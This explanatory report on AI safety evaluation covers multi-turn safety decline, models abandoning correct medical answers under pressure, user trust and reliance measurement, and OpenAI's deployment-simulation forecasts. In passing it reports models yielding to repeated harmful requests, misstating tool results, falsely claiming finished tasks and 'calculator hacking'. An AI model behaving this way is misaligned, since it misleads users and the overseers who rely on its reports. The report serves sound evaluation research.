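Online and offline results have agreed in direction before. After OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, undesired replies on its automated tests fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated reductions of 65%, 65% and about 80%, though the self-harm estimate also included the effect of new safeguards. These were large improvements, and a small decline in safety is much harder to confirm.

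### Three small models over 51 replies

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed three open models for much longer than most tests do. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled every reply.

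In the short conversations, each side wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers followed every branch until the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. They could not follow every branch of a longer conversation, because the number doubles with each message, so they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request and continued them to the model's 51st reply. (The paper counts messages from both sides, so its depth of 101 is the model's 51st reply.)

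The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe, in percent.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

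In every row, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. If other models behave similarly, a tester with a small budget would learn more from many conversations of about six replies than from a few very long ones. But the decline continued after the sixth reply, so a short test would overstate safety at the fiftieth.

These results can't show how common the problem is because they all come from two requests, and thousands of conversations about the same request provide much less information than the same number about different requests. The first-reply figures are also uncertain. Each of the ten repetitions began with two first replies, so a score of 100% means 20 safe replies out of 20, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

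The study also can't rank the models, and wasn't meant to. Each model played its own user, so a model that was better at pursuing the request also faced a more demanding user.

The study also does not show that length itself caused the decline, because the number of messages, the user's repeated requests and the model's own concessions all increase together as a conversation continues. Salmani and Lewis suggest that models may attend unevenly to long texts or tend to go along with the user's position, but they did not test either explanation.

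A tester could separate some of these causes by asking the same final question alone, after a long harmless conversation, and after a long conversation about the question's subject. If the model fails only in the last case, the conversation's subject is a more likely cause than its length.

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models on Japanese conversations about medical ethics, with 10 as the safest score. The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first reply to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. But in their example conversation, the first message is harmless and the last is openly harmful. If the other conversations follow the same pattern, some of the fall comes from harder requests.

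### Holding a right answer and accepting a correction

A model can also fail in a long conversation by abandoning a correct position under pressure. Evaluations should measure both whether it resists that pressure and whether it accepts valid corrections, because a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score on resistance alone.

*Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exams and from real cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Each model first chose between two options. The researchers then suggested the remaining options one at a time, and each time the model could stick to its answer or switch.

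The test measures three behaviours. In the first version, the model starts with the right answer and has to keep it as the researchers suggest wrong ones. In the second, the researchers remove the right answer, so the model has to keep choosing "none of the above". In the third, the model correctly chooses "none of the above", and the researchers then suggest either the right answer or another wrong one.

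The table gives results for the JAMA cases, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy with all options shown at once | Kept the right answer to the end | Kept "none of the above" to the end | Accepted a right suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 92.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 94.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 61.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 88.2 | 46.9 |
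| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 93.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

GPT-4o accepted right suggestions slightly more often than GPT-5.2 did, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The gap between a model's acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions measures how well it distinguishes them. That gap was 72.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 41.4 for GPT-4o.

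Most models kept the right answer during a conversation less often than they chose it when shown all the options at once. Averaged over the 17 models, accuracy on the US exam questions fell from 57.4% to 41.0%. The researchers call this loss a "conversation tax". Larger models lost accuracy too, and Llama-3.1 70B dropped 29.4 points on the JAMA cases.

Part of the average may come from random answering rather than giving in. Three of the Qwen-3 models finished with about 13% on the JAMA cases and the Indian exam questions, and about 6% on the US ones. A model that flipped a coin at every step would finish with 12.5% after three steps and 6.3% after four. The three models also accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, a little under 50%. If they were answering at random, the reason may be that the test required an immediate answer in a fixed format.

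The reported losses for "none of the above" also need correcting, because they seem to use the wrong baseline. Guo and colleagues report that this behaviour suffered most, with an average loss of 32.4 points on the US questions. But their starting figures for it are identical to the accuracy figures in every row, and elsewhere they describe Llama-3.1 70B's starting rate, listed as 73.6%, as near or below chance. The final rates are still useful. Models kept "none of the above" to the end less often than they kept a right answer (25.0% against 41.0% on the US questions).

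The study only loosely resembles a real conversation, since patients don't suggest diagnoses from a list or ask a chatbot to keep or change its answer. But it is easy to grade without an automated grader because every question has a known answer. A tester could write similar pairs for a safety test. For the painkiller questions, the user might reply "but the leaflet says I can take two more", which would be true in half the conversations and false in the other half.

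### What Anthropic's tests add

Anthropic reports multi-turn results by subject, and these often differ from its single-reply results. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found that the model was safer than Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, less safe in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations, and about the same on child safety and mental health. On single requests, the new model was slightly less safe overall, mainly on illegal drugs. A single average over all subjects and conversation lengths would have hidden most of these differences.

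The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same model. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Testers need both because long-conversation tests don't simply measure the same thing at a higher difficulty.

Averages can also miss changes in style that matter in long conversations. Opus 5 performed similarly to its predecessor in multi-turn tests, but Anthropic noted that its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, such as advice to people who use drugs. The extra detail may be harmless in a single reply but add up over 20 replies.

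A product's instructions to the model can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the instructions on claude.ai and said it was working on a fix in training. As with single replies, evaluators should therefore report whether the model had those instructions when it was tested.

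Changes to the tests make it harder to follow progress over time. *Section 8*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model replied appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, against 64% for Opus 4.6. Hugobowne attributes the gain to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for concerns about the role of AI. The 30-point gain reflects better behaviour if Anthropic regraded Opus 4.6 in the same way; otherwise, some of it comes from the graders. Anthropic also updated its tracking and surveillance tests for Sonnet 5, so scores from before and after that change aren't directly comparable.

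Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed some decline on the system card's harmlessness tests but considered most of the rates still very high, and suspected that the model was often right where the scoring guide marked it wrong. This is one reader's impression, but people could easily check it by regrading a sample of the failures.

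### Checking the test

A simulated user has to resemble the people it stands in for. Testers can compare simulated and real conversations on simple features, such as message length and how often the subject changes. They can also mix the two and ask clinicians to pick out the simulated ones. If the clinicians do no better than chance, the simulation is at least plausible. A convincing simulation may still cover too narrow a range of people, so testers should also check that it includes users who are vague, joke about their distress or change the subject.

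A simulated user may also continue for 50 replies because its instructions require it, while a real person might have left after the third. If each reply independently had a 3.3% chance of failure, 90% of three-reply conversations would have no failures, compared with 51% of 20-reply conversations. Testers should therefore report results at several lengths and weight them by how long real conversations on the subject last. They should also score the longest conversations separately, because the people who stay longest may be the most distressed.

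The simulated user can drift from its role during a conversation. In Salmani and Lewis's study, the classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe as conversations went on, while the model's replies became less safe. This suggests that the replies did not become less safe because the user's messages became more harmful. But a message that looks harmless can still serve a harmful goal, so the labels don't prove that the user put less pressure on the model.

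Testers can check a simulated user for drift by having people rate its messages at, for example, replies 5, 25 and 50, without seeing the model's replies. Some change is legitimate, since a kind reply may calm a frightened person. To tell this from drift, testers can run the simulated user several times against the same prewritten replies. If it still softens or forgets its situation, the simulation is at fault.

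Long conversations are harder to grade than short ones. A reply that looks harmless alone may be dangerous because of something the user said 30 messages earlier, and a grader that sees only the last few messages will miss it. But a grader that sees the whole conversation may overlook details, or judge a careful reply harshly because the conversation around it is disturbing. Testers can measure how many violations a grader misses by inserting known ones at different points in a conversation. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful throughout, but the grader catches 90% of harmful replies early in a conversation and only 60% late in it. The model would seem to become safer, because the measured rate would fall from 9% to 6%.

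False alarms add up over a conversation, so a grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies could flag a third of all safe 20-reply conversations. These errors affect measures that depend on single labels, such as the turn of first violation, more than they affect averages. The two automated graders that Liu and colleagues used had a correlation of only 0.64 on individual replies but 0.975 on the models' average scores. They could therefore rank models reliably even though they often disagreed about which replies were bad. For conversation-level measures, people should review every reply that determines whether a conversation counts as clean.

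The last step is to check the simulated results against real long conversations. A developer can have people label the violations in a random sample of these conversations, then compare the violation rate at each length with the simulated rate. The sample will contain few conversations about any one danger, so the developer may need to search for relevant ones, which brings all the problems of detecting rare events. The developer can also replay real conversations with a new model to check it before release.

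A test confined to one conversation will miss some failures that depend on what the user said in an earlier one. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was researching how a model could respond properly to someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, many health conversations looked riskier once the judge could see what users had revealed in earlier chats. Tests of a product that remembers its users should therefore include a second conversation, in which the user asks a question that seems ordinary and is dangerous only because of what they said in the first.

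## Measuring user trust and reliance

The tests described so far grade what the model writes. If a chatbot approves a dangerous dose of paracetamol, it harms only the people who take that dose, so testers also need to know whether users believe the model, check its answers and act on them. Researchers often call this "trust", but the word covers four things that need separate measurements.

| Quantity | What it describes | Painkiller example | Usual measure |
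|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user's attitude to the system | "I am confident in this chatbot" | Questionnaire |
| Reliance | What the user does with a particular answer | Takes the dose the chatbot approved | Experiment |
| Dependence | A lasting pattern that can harm the user | Feels unable to take any tablet without asking | Questionnaire, repeated over time |
| Trustworthiness | How far the system deserves trust | Rarely approves a prohibited dose | Safety and capability tests |

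*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision the user should have kept. Dependence builds up as people keep giving the model tasks they could do themselves. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a medication just once and takes a double dose on its advice has over-relied on it without depending on it.

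How much people trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it invents facts and is weak at maths, yet they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. The study used interviews and had students think aloud, so it is better at explaining this mismatch than at measuring its size. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of trust and reliance measures, adds that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust.

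### When trust rises for the wrong reasons

Trust helps users only if it matches what the system can do. Researchers call this calibrated trust. Too little trust makes people ignore good advice, and too much makes them follow bad advice.

Testers would learn more by asking about trust on a model's strong and weak subjects separately, and checking whether the ratings differ, than by averaging the ratings. Suppose a chatbot is right about cold remedies 95% of the time and about drug interactions 60% of the time, and users rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7 on both. An update that only makes the chatbot sound more confident raises both ratings to 6. The average improves, but users are now more likely to follow the 40% of its advice on drug interactions that is wrong.

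Trust scores also depend on who answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that people who understood language models less reported more trust in them for health information. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for AI users, describes a study of 800 Israeli adults in which those who knew more about how to judge AI-generated information trusted it less. A trust score can therefore rise because a product has reached less informed users.

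### Validating a trust questionnaire

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers had used it for more than 20 years with little validation before *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested it on AI systems in four studies.

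Validating the scale starts with its items, which its creators wrote from groups of words that people associate with trust in machines. A good item should correlate with the rest of the scale. "I can trust the system" correlated with the total score at 0.84 to 0.91, but "I am familiar with the system" reached only 0.33 to 0.39. That makes sense, because people can be familiar with a system that has often failed them.

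Factor analysis then shows whether the items belong together. In the first study, with 270 people, the items split into a trust group and a distrust group. McGrath and colleagues tested this structure on 270 new people, because a structure chosen to fit one sample will fit it partly by chance. The CFI, a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.95 counts as good, was 0.96. The RMSEA, where 0 is perfect and good models stay below 0.06, was 0.09. Overall, the fit was acceptable but not excellent. The distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and the researchers accept that the wording may have caused the split.

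Internal consistency shows whether the items agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is approximately:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The full scale had an alpha of 0.94 in each of the first two studies, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.57. Because 12 items are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item short form that asks how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items requires an average correlation of about 0.92. The short form is therefore close to asking one question three times, so it gives consistent results but measures a narrower range of attitudes than the full scale.

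Scores on a trust questionnaire should also change when the system gets better or worse. McGrath and colleagues gave people a short story in which an AI assistant helped them choose a phone plan. In the performance study (182 people), the assistant recommended either a good plan or one with poor reception. In the integrity study (180 people), it either ranked plans by quality or put sponsored ones first. About half the people in each study answered the full scale and the rest the short form. In the table, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

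| | Full scale | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after bad and good performance | 3.45 and 5.05 (*d* = 1.6) | 2.66 and 5.22 (*d* = 2.1) |
| Trust after low and high integrity | 3.19 and 4.79 (*d* = 1.8) | 2.92 and 5.30 (*d* = 1.9) |
| Variance in intentions explained, performance study | 80% | 85% |
| Variance in intentions explained, integrity study | 76% | 88% |

These are very large effects, but people were reacting to a few sentences about a system they had never used. Scores on the short form changed with the integrity story, even though the form contains nothing about honesty. That may be because the user in the low-integrity version also paid too much, so people had a bad outcome to react to as well as dishonesty.

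The last two rows show how well a statistical model that included the trust score predicted what people said they would do. Trust added 19 to 37 percentage points to what the other variables explained. But people rated their trust and their intentions in the same survey, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close in meaning to "I can trust the system". McGrath and colleagues point out that people don't always act on their intentions.

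Trust ratings tend to be more weakly linked to behaviour than to intentions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), where people made a decision before and after talking to an AI, only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether they followed it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. The coefficients for intentions in McGrath and colleagues' last two studies were between 0.66 and 0.92. Earlier studies reviewed in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a person's general tendency to trust doesn't predict reliance. In that paper's own experiment, users rate their trust after each decision and the rating is compared with what they do on the next one, a good design for testing a questionnaire against behaviour.

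Some questionnaires do pass such a test. Verí describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which researchers developed in six studies with 1,341 people. Those who scored higher were also better at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. Unchecked self-reports can be nearly useless as a guide to skill. Verí pooled three comparisons of people's self-rated knowledge of AI with their test scores and found a correlation of about 0.06.

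### Questionnaires about dependence

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) developed a new dependence questionnaire, *LLM-D12*. They wrote 26 items, tested them on 27 people and reworded some that sounded accusing. They then collected answers from 526 British users and removed items that gave inconsistent results or fitted no factor, which left 12. Six concern instrumental dependency ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy") and six concern relationship dependency ("It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others").

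The researchers looked for the structure in one random half of the sample and confirmed it in the other, with 263 people in each. The CFI was 0.958, the RMSEA was 0.076, and the two parts had alphas of 0.84 and 0.91. A one-factor version fitted much worse. The second half may not have been entirely new to them, since the paper also describes an initial analysis of the full sample. The two parts only just passed one test of whether they are distinct. In that test, each part must explain more of the variance in its own items (0.504 for the instrumental part) than it shares with the other part (0.503). A second test separated them more clearly.

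Seven of the eight items where agreement meant less dependence, such as being equally certain without the model, failed the first check. The final scale has only one such item, so people who tend to agree with any statement will look more dependent than they are.

*LLM-D12* measures each person once, so it can't show whether scores are stable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency*, which describes a different scale, reports a retest reliability of 0.87, where 1 means that people's scores did not change between sessions. Its six studies included 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. High scorers reported more loneliness and procrastination and did worse on tasks. These links don't show that dependence caused the problems, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

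A high score isn't necessarily a sign of harm either. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that dependency may simply reflect a level of reliance that could become a problem in some settings, and *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) says the scale doesn't diagnose addiction. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version*, warn that many other scales produce a single severity score, which can be the same for someone who uses a model to work faster and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. Their sample of 386 people included only those who used a model almost daily or felt dependent on one, so its average score is a poor guide to users in general.

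Poorly chosen survey questions can reward dependence on AI. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students and found that the most careful users scored lowest on achievement. The questions asked what students had achieved by using AI, so a student who wrote most of an essay alone would score low.

OpenAI's emotional reliance score doesn't fill this gap, because it grades the model's replies and not what happens to users.

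### Measuring what people do

Most reliance experiments have the same steps. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Counting how often the final answer agrees with the AI is simple but misleading, because some people would have given that answer anyway. Researchers therefore often count how many people switch to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice:

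weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75.

None of these numbers shows whether people rely on advice appropriately, accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure that, the tester has to know which advice was wrong, usually by planting errors, and report both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

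Ibrahim and colleagues explain that reliance is harder to measure with chatbots, because a reply can be half right, the user may accept its argument but not its conclusion, and the model may influence a decision over several turns without recommending anything. They suggest also recording whether users open the sources and how much they change a draft. Changes to a draft are often measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the AI's text and the user's final version, divided by the text's length. Edit distance can mislead, because deleting "not " from a sentence about a drug takes only four changes and reverses the advice, while a user may change hundreds of characters polishing the style of a wrong answer without correcting it.

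### A worked comparison of two versions

Suppose a model's advice is right 80% of the time, and users who reject it decide for themselves and are right half the time. With version A of the model, users accept 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Version B gives the same advice in a more confident tone, and users accept 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

| Outcome, as a share of all decisions | Version A | Version B |
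|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 64% | 76% |
| Rejects right advice, decides correctly | 8% | 2% |
| Rejects right advice, decides wrongly | 8% | 2% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 6% | 14% |
| Rejects wrong advice, decides correctly | 7% | 3% |
| Rejects wrong advice, decides wrongly | 7% | 3% |
| Correct decisions in total | 79% | 81% |

Version B has better final accuracy, and its users would probably report more trust. But they accept wrong advice in 14% of decisions, up from 6%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has also narrowed from 50 percentage points to 25, so B's users are worse at telling right advice from wrong.

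Which version is safer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 decisions, B leads to eight more mistakes from following wrong advice than A does, and ten fewer that users make on their own. If all mistakes are equally harmful, B is slightly safer. If a mistake from following the model does more than 1.25 times as much harm as one of the user's own, A is safer. For painkillers, the tester would have to check whether the wrong advice is too cautious or too permissive. If it mostly tells people to wait when they could safely take a tablet, B's eight extra mistakes leave some people in pain for a few more hours. If it mostly approves prohibited doses, those mistakes could cause liver damage.

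The ranking also depends on the users and the questions. If users who reject the advice are right more than 60% of the time, as pharmacists might be, A leads to more correct decisions. The same is true if the model's accuracy falls below about 73%, which could easily happen on harder questions. A tester should therefore measure how well people do without the model and repeat the comparison on subjects where the model is weak.

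### What controlled experiments have found

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several interfaces for advice that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. People were therefore more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice by about 12 points with the first interface and 13 with the second. As in the worked example, the interface changed how willing people were to follow the AI, but here it hardly changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

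Over the whole experiment, people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in about 64% of trials. They would have reached 75% by following all the advice. A developer could therefore raise the 64% by making people accept all advice more often, so the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice need to be reported separately.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice, but only partly. A consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers and 21% of the time when they were very confident. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the final trials without feedback, models changed the minds of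 89% of the unsure people and 44% of the confident ones. Few users find out promptly that a chatbot's health advice was wrong, so the results without feedback are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

Lowering users' trust in an AI doesn't necessarily change their behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which of them the papers support. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with an ordinary one that only cited sources. They trusted the AI significantly less with the new interface, but didn't edit its text more. Martin-Boyle et al. attribute this to the effort of checking claims under time pressure. A test that measured only trust would have counted the interface as a success, although with 26 people the study could have missed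 a modest change in editing.

In a study of 500 people, Zhou and colleagues found that cards explaining the risks of AI health information lowered trust by about half a standard deviation (*d* = −0.45) compared with a generic disclaimer. On average, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. With the cards, confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those less inclined to analytical thinking. Participants reported their confidence in these decisions, but the study did not test whether the decisions were good.

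### What chat logs can show

Conversation logs avoid the artificial setting of an experiment and cover far more people. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked. A language model labelled 28.7% of those responses as asking for evidence or disputing the answer, and the rest as continuing without a visible challenge.

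That doesn't mean users accepted the other 71.3%. Someone who checks the answer elsewhere, finds it wrong and leaves will look the same as someone who believes it, or will be missing from the analysis, which requires a next message. The logs don't record clicks on sources, unspoken doubts or what people did afterwards. They also don't show whether the answer was right, so a drop in challenges could mean that the model had improved or that users had stopped checking.

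One person checked the model's labels on 200 examples of each kind and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many challenges the model had missed. People had chosen to share many of the conversations publicly, and these may differ from private ones. Logs are still useful for finding where an answer gives users little to check. Nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% included a web address.

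### Outcomes weeks later

Some harms appear only after people have acted on a model's advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Eight groups talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

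In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, so talking about a personal problem added only about 16 percentage points. These figures are self-reported, and people may remember doing what they had already planned. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Their long-run well-being was no better than the control group's.

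The trial can't show whether people would follow harmful advice, because a filter blocked and regenerated any reply it judged harmful. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, which is reassuring about the model in these conversations. Reliance of 75% is a much smaller problem with a model that rarely gives bad advice than with one that gives it more often.

### Whether to include trust in release tests

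There are good reasons to leave trust and reliance out of release tests. A trial like Luettgau and colleagues' takes weeks, and developers may update a model before the results arrive. Tests with people need ethical approval, and nobody should give participants dangerous advice to see whether they take it. Results vary with people's knowledge and confidence, so a single average may describe few users. Developers could also argue that reliance depends on the interface and the user, and that they should be judged only on whether their models' answers are right.

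Some of these objections are strong arguments against trust questionnaires, which are quick but can give scores that move in the wrong direction, and against measuring dependence before release, when nobody has used the model for long enough. They are weaker arguments against measuring reliance, because wrong advice does more damage if a model's tone makes people accept it more often, and tests of the answers alone won't detect that. Ibrahim and colleagues add that better models may make the problem harder to see, because their remaining mistakes are more convincing.

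A short experiment with the old and new versions would also cost much less than a long trial. Detecting a rise in accepted wrong advice from 30% to 40%, with the usual 80% power, takes about 350 independent decisions about wrong advice per version. If each person answers 25 questions, five of them with wrong advice, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, about 130 people per version would be enough. The wrong advice can concern harmless subjects or imaginary patients, and researchers can correct it at the end. Limiting it to one question in five matches a model that is right 80% of the time. People who notice more errors than that may become more careful than they would be at home.

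Such an experiment would not reproduce the pressure of a real illness or the habits people form over months. Researchers should break down the results by how much participants know about the subject and about AI, because a more persuasive model is most dangerous for the users least able to spot a mistake. This breakdown requires more participants.

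## Forecasting behaviour after release and checking the forecast

A developer can check a safety test's predictive validity by making a falsifiable forecast about real use. Before release, it records how often it expects each kind of bad reply and chooses the grader that will count them. After release, it runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the observed rates with the forecast.

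Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome keeps the two rates comparable, but it also puts the same errors in both. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The forecast and the outcome will both be about 12 per 100,000, so the forecast will look accurate even though about 10 of those 12 are false alarms. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged replies.

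### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published tests of a method it calls deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model replies to conversations that real users had with an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation only up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply.

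An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The researchers add any important ones to their list, choose a fixed grading prompt for each behaviour and count how often each occurs, which gives them the forecast rates. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations. They then check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

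Like OpenAI's standard tests, this method uses fixed transcripts, but it samples them at random instead of choosing difficult ones, so the resulting rate can serve as an estimate for ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly involved misleading the user, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers could replay a predecessor's conversations for three of the four models, so they made 60 forecasts, one for each behaviour in each model. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, and those for GPT-5.4 without having seen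 the outcomes.

### How far off a forecast is

The researchers measure a miss by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error factor = max(forecast / observed, observed / forecast)

For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25.1 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 39.0, an error factor of 39.0 / 25.1, or about 1.55. A forecast of 60.6 would have had the same error factor. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add half a case to every count and one to every total, so a behaviour that never appears in 200,000 replies gets a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

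The factor treats forecasts that are too high and too low the same, but a forecast that is too low is more worrying for a developer deciding on a release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
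|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating facts it has reason to doubt | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

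The method's best result is in the second row, where it correctly forecast that the behaviour would triple. Its worst is in the last row, for calculator hacking, which means doing sums in the browser tool and then acting as if a web search had taken place. The method forecast that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would have a high correlation, because common behaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. Recalculating from the published GPT-5.4 figures gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates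 would continue. The median error factor is about 1.5 for both.

### Predicting the direction of change

A simulation is more useful if it shows which behaviours are about to change. Williams and colleagues compared one with OpenAI's challenging prompts, the difficult conversations behind many of the scores in its system cards. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

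Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. None of the models had failed any of those prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is a weakness of a saturated test, but a different problem from predicting the wrong direction. The simulation's only miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The challenging prompts also missed this.

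Nobody knows before release which behaviours will have changed a lot. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the challenging prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance. A developer should probably ignore small forecast changes and look into large ones.

### The preregistered test

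For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests, filing them publicly before seeing the outcomes. They expected the simulation to beat two simpler forecasts. One assumed every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The other converted scores on the challenging prompts into rates, using a line fitted to only three earlier models. The preregistered score measures how improbable each forecast made the number of bad replies that later occurred, averaged over the behaviours.

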